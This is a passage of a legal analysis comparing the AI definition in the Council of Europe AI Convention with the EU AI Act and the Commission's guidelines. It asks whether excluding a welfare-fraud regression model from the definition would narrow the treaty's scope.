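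This answer works well when vagueness brings too many programs into the treaty, but not when a government uses that vagueness to keep a program out. The risk of exclusion is probably greatest for large rule-based welfare systems, which can affect many people, because the OECD's guidance doesn't settle whether they count as AI systems.

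## How the definition compares with the EU AI Act

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) defines an "AI system" in nearly the same words as the Convention. Both definitions follow the OECD's 2023 text.

| Element | OECD definition (2023) | Convention, Article 2 | AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Machine-based | Machine-based | Machine-based |
| Autonomy | Varies between systems (second sentence) | Varies between systems (second sentence) | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
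| Adaptiveness | Varies between systems (second sentence) | Varies between systems (second sentence) | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |
| Objectives | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Inference | "infers" from input how to generate outputs | "infers" from input how to generate outputs | "infers" from input how to generate outputs |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
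| Effect on environments | "can influence" | "may influence" | "can influence" |

The AI Act includes autonomy and adaptiveness in the definition itself. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so including it doesn't change which systems qualify. Autonomy is required, but the requirement is easy to meet. In its guidelines on the definition, the European Commission requires only some reasonable independence from human involvement, and it counts a program that takes typed-in data and produces a recommendation by itself. The city's regression does at least that much. It is hard to think of a system that infers, and so meets Article 2, but lacks the autonomy the AI Act requires.

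The phrase about autonomy comes from the OECD's 2019 definition. The OECD replaced that wording in 2023, but the EU kept it, so Article 3(1) combines the two OECD texts.

The difference between "may" and "can" probably has no legal effect. The French text of the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* uses the phrase *peuvent influer sur*, in which *peuvent* can translate either word, and the French version of the AI Act uses the same verb. The Committee of Ministers corrected the French treaty text in April 2025, but Article 2 reads the same in the uncorrected version, the Council of Europe's *Convention-cadre du Conseil de l'Europe sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024).

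### From a list of techniques to the OECD wording

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 defined AI by how people build it. An AI system was software that used at least one technique listed in an annex and generated outputs for objectives humans had defined. The annex had three groups of techniques: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and a third that included statistical approaches and optimisation methods. The city's regression would have qualified under the first and third groups.

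In December 2022 the member states' governments agreed on a narrower definition, partly to separate AI from simpler software. They kept the first two groups of techniques, dropped the third, and required a system to infer how to achieve its objectives. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 named no techniques and was closer to the OECD's definition. The two sides reached a deal in December 2023, a month after the OECD adopted its new text, and the final definition follows that text. Machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches now appear only in recital 12, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law.

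Recital 12 still covers machine learning, and fitting a regression to past cases is a standard form of it. The argument that the regression is excluded because lawmakers deliberately removed statistics is therefore weak.

### What each definition triggers

Classifying a program as AI can create duties for a state or the EU under the Convention, and for the companies and public bodies that supply or use the program under the AI Act. The Act bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It imposes product rules on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, documentation and human oversight, and requires transparency about some others. According to the European Commission, the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act.

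Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For most other breaches the limits are €15 million and 3 per cent. Each member state decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help public authorities evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or grant, reduce or reclaim them. A score used to select welfare claims for investigation probably belongs on that list. If it does, the city would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the regression, assign people to oversee it and inform claimants about it, but only if the regression is an AI system.

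### Recital 12 and paragraph 24

Recital 12 of the EU AI Act and paragraph 24 of the Explanatory Report both contrast AI with "simpler traditional software systems" and refer to rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". One text was clearly based on the other, or both had a common source.

The EU wording probably came first. The Explanatory Report lists the AI Act, "adopted on 13 March 2024", among the instruments the drafters took into account. The European Parliament voted on the Act that day, and its text was largely settled by then, although it became law only in June, after the Committee of Ministers had adopted the Convention in May.

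Recital 12 and paragraph 24 differ slightly. Recital 12 distinguishes AI from "simpler traditional software systems or programming approaches", and separately says that the definition should not cover systems based on human-written rules. One could therefore argue that some traditional software is outside the definition even though its rules came from data. Paragraph 24 combines the two ideas and describes only traditional software based on human-written rules. A regression whose weights came from past cases does not match that description.

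Recital 12 also states that the capacity to infer goes beyond "basic data processing". The Commission later relied on this phrase to exclude regression. Neither Article 2 nor paragraph 24 contains it.

### The Commission guidelines

The AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on the definition. The Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and formally adopted the guidelines on 29 July. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

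The guidelines divide Article 3(1) into seven elements: a machine-based system, autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs and influence on an environment. A system need not show every element during both development and use. As in the OECD memorandum, inference includes deriving a model from data during development.

The European Commission then describes four kinds of system that are, or may be, outside the definition even though some of them can infer "in a narrow manner":

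- **Systems that improve mathematical optimisation.** One example is a machine learning model that approximates the behaviour of clouds so that a weather simulation runs faster. Another predicts network traffic to help allocate a satellite's bandwidth.
- **Basic data processing.** A database query that finds last month's customers is outside the definition, as is a dashboard that charts sales without recommending anything.
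- **Classical heuristics.** These are rules of thumb for finding good solutions quickly. The example is a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions with a formula, without learning from data.
- **Simple prediction.** A program might forecast tomorrow's temperature as last week's average, or always predict a share's historical average price.

In the paragraph on optimisation, the Commission states that linear or logistic regression methods "fall outside the scope" of the definition. It accepts that these models can infer, but considers them basic data processing. It adds that long-established use may be a sign of this.

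The same guidelines also give reasons to include the city's regression. They describe supervised learning, in which a system learns from past cases with known answers, and their examples include spam filters and fraud detection systems trained on labelled transactions. The city trained its regression in the same way, on past claims that officials had marked as correct or mistaken. The guidelines do not require a spam filter or fraud detector to use a more complex method than regression.

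The sentence on regression may therefore have a narrower meaning. It is about systems that "improve mathematical optimisation" or speed up established methods, and the examples that follow concern physics and satellites. On this reading, the Commission meant to exclude tools that make a calculation faster, not every regression that scores people. But the next sentence refers to "those models", which supports a broader reading, and a company that wants to avoid the Act will probably rely on the broader reading.

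### Criticisms and replies

The AI Act's list of high-risk systems supports the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' view that logistic regression meets the Act's definition. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and banks have used logistic regression for this purpose for decades. If the definition excluded every logistic regression, much of the software that the list seems intended to cover would fall outside the Act.

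Two of the tests in the guidelines also have no basis in Article 3(1). One considers how long a method has been used, which does not determine whether a system infers. The other excludes systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Suppose the city replaced its regression with a large neural network that was no more accurate. Read literally, the second test might exclude the network if regression counts as a basic rule, even though the network would be harder to understand and at least as likely to treat claimants unfairly.

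The chess example is hard to reconcile with the OECD memorandum, which treats Deep Blue as AI. Deep Blue also searched through possible moves and scored positions. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that count as AI, so it is unclear why they exclude this kind of search.

There are reasonable arguments for excluding some systems from the definition. Without a lower limit, it might cover a shop's spreadsheet that forecasts demand from average sales, which few people would call AI. The European Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically and says that no list of excluded systems can be exhaustive. A regulator could therefore treat the exclusions as starting points and examine what a particular system does.

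The first reply supports excluding averages better than it supports excluding regression. A program that gives every welfare claim the same average risk of error cannot single anyone out, whereas the regression is used to tell claimants apart. Excluding harmless software is also less important than it seems, because the Act imposes no requirements on most AI systems.

### Later changes

When the European Commission announced the guidelines, it described them as "designed to evolve over time" and promised to update them in light of practical experience. The July 2025 text still excludes regression. It cites no judgment on the meaning of "AI system", and Villalobos-Quesada, writing in 2026, still found no clear criteria for inference. The Court of Justice has probably not yet settled what "AI system" means.

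The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 by adopting the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which is meant to simplify the Act's application. The amendments appear to leave the definition in Article 3(1) unchanged. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the main changes as new deadlines, clearer powers for supervisory authorities and mechanisms to help people apply the rules. A new definition would have affected the rest of the Act, so AKOS would probably have mentioned it. The amendments also ban two more practices from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados.

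The new deadlines matter for the welfare example. The omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as benefits and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027. If the Convention received its four remaining ratifications in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027. The treaty might then bind the EU for some months before the main rules meant to implement it apply, even for systems that everybody agrees are AI.

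### Would excluding the regression narrow the treaty?

The last sentence of paragraph 24 allows Parties to specify the definition further in domestic law for "legal certainty and precision, without limiting its scope". A Party could publish a list of techniques that always count as AI, or explain how to assess a knowledge-based system. It could not use this permission to exclude systems that Article 2 covers.

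Under the previous section's reading of Article 2, the regression is an AI system because a computer derived its weights from past cases, so a rule that excluded all logistic regression would narrow the definition. The Commission accepted that these models infer but excluded them for another reason, which amounts to adding a condition that the treaty lacks. If it had argued that regression does not infer, it could have presented the exclusion as a clarification of a vague term.

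The Council of the European Union, in which the member states' ministers meet, approved the Convention in April 2026. Article 3 of its *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) provides that the EU will implement the Convention "exclusively through" the AI Act and other relevant EU law. This makes the issue more serious, because if the AI Act does not apply to the regression, claimants have to rely on that other law.

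The EU has three main arguments that it would still comply. One is that paragraph 24 is only commentary. This does not help much, because Article 2 is binding and a Party cannot normally use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty.

A better argument is that the guidelines are not binding either. Once in force, treaties the EU has concluded bind its institutions and member states, and the Court of Justice interprets EU legislation consistently with them where it can. It could easily do so here, since Article 3(1) of the AI Act uses the same verb, "infers", as Article 2 of the Convention. The Act is therefore compatible with the Convention, and only a broad reading of the guidelines is not. But a case could take years to reach the Court, and until then many companies and authorities will follow the guidelines.

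The third argument relies on Article 1(2), which lets a Party use laws that are not specific to AI. The Council of the European Union lists data protection and non-discrimination law among the rules that complement the AI Act. EU data protection law applies to the city's regression because the regression processes personal data. The EU's directive on racial equality covers social security, so it would help a claimant who suspects ethnic bias.

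This third argument is the strongest, but it has to be tested separately for each duty. Data protection law covers part of what the Convention demands, since it requires an assessment of risky processing and gives people access to their data. It may not cover everything in Article 16, which calls for continuing management of risks to democracy and the rule of law as well as to individual rights. The argument is weaker still for private companies, because the EU relies on the AI Act for them in its declaration and says only that other EU law "may also apply".

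On balance, the narrower reading of the guidelines is better because it fits their fraud detection example and the high-risk list, and avoids a conflict with the treaty. If regulators adopt the broader reading, the EU would be using a narrower concept of AI than the one in the treaty it ratified. Whether it broke the treaty would then depend on how well its other laws covered the systems left out.

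### Article 27(2)

The EU might also rely on Article 27(2) of the Convention, under which Parties that are members of the EU apply EU rules in their relations with one another. The Explanatory Report says that this reflects the EU's close integration, and that "European Union law" includes court decisions. The clause seems to allow the AI Act's definition to prevail inside the EU.

The clause, however, allows EU rules to apply only "without prejudice to the object and purpose" of the Convention and to its full application with other Parties. If Norway ratifies, the EU will have to apply the whole Convention in its relations with Norway, including Article 2 as written. It would be strange if a Norwegian claimant living in the city could then expect more protection than a French one, and Article 17 requires Parties to implement the Convention without discrimination on any ground.

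The clause refers to Parties that are EU members, but the Council of the European Union decided that only the Union itself should become a Party, so for now there are no member states whose mutual relations the clause could govern. A second sentence extends it to other Parties bound by EU rules, which the Explanatory Report links to participation in the EU's internal market. Norway is in that position. Neither Norway's declaration under the Convention nor Ukraine's changes the definition.

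The member states could still join later. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If it does not get enough votes to reflect its weight, the Commission should propose that the member states join alongside it. With 27 votes, the EU might have more influence than any other Party over a recommendation on what Article 2 means, depending on the voting rules. It could then defend the exclusion of regression in the one body with a clear mandate to question it. But the other Parties must first agree to the rules of procedure by consensus.
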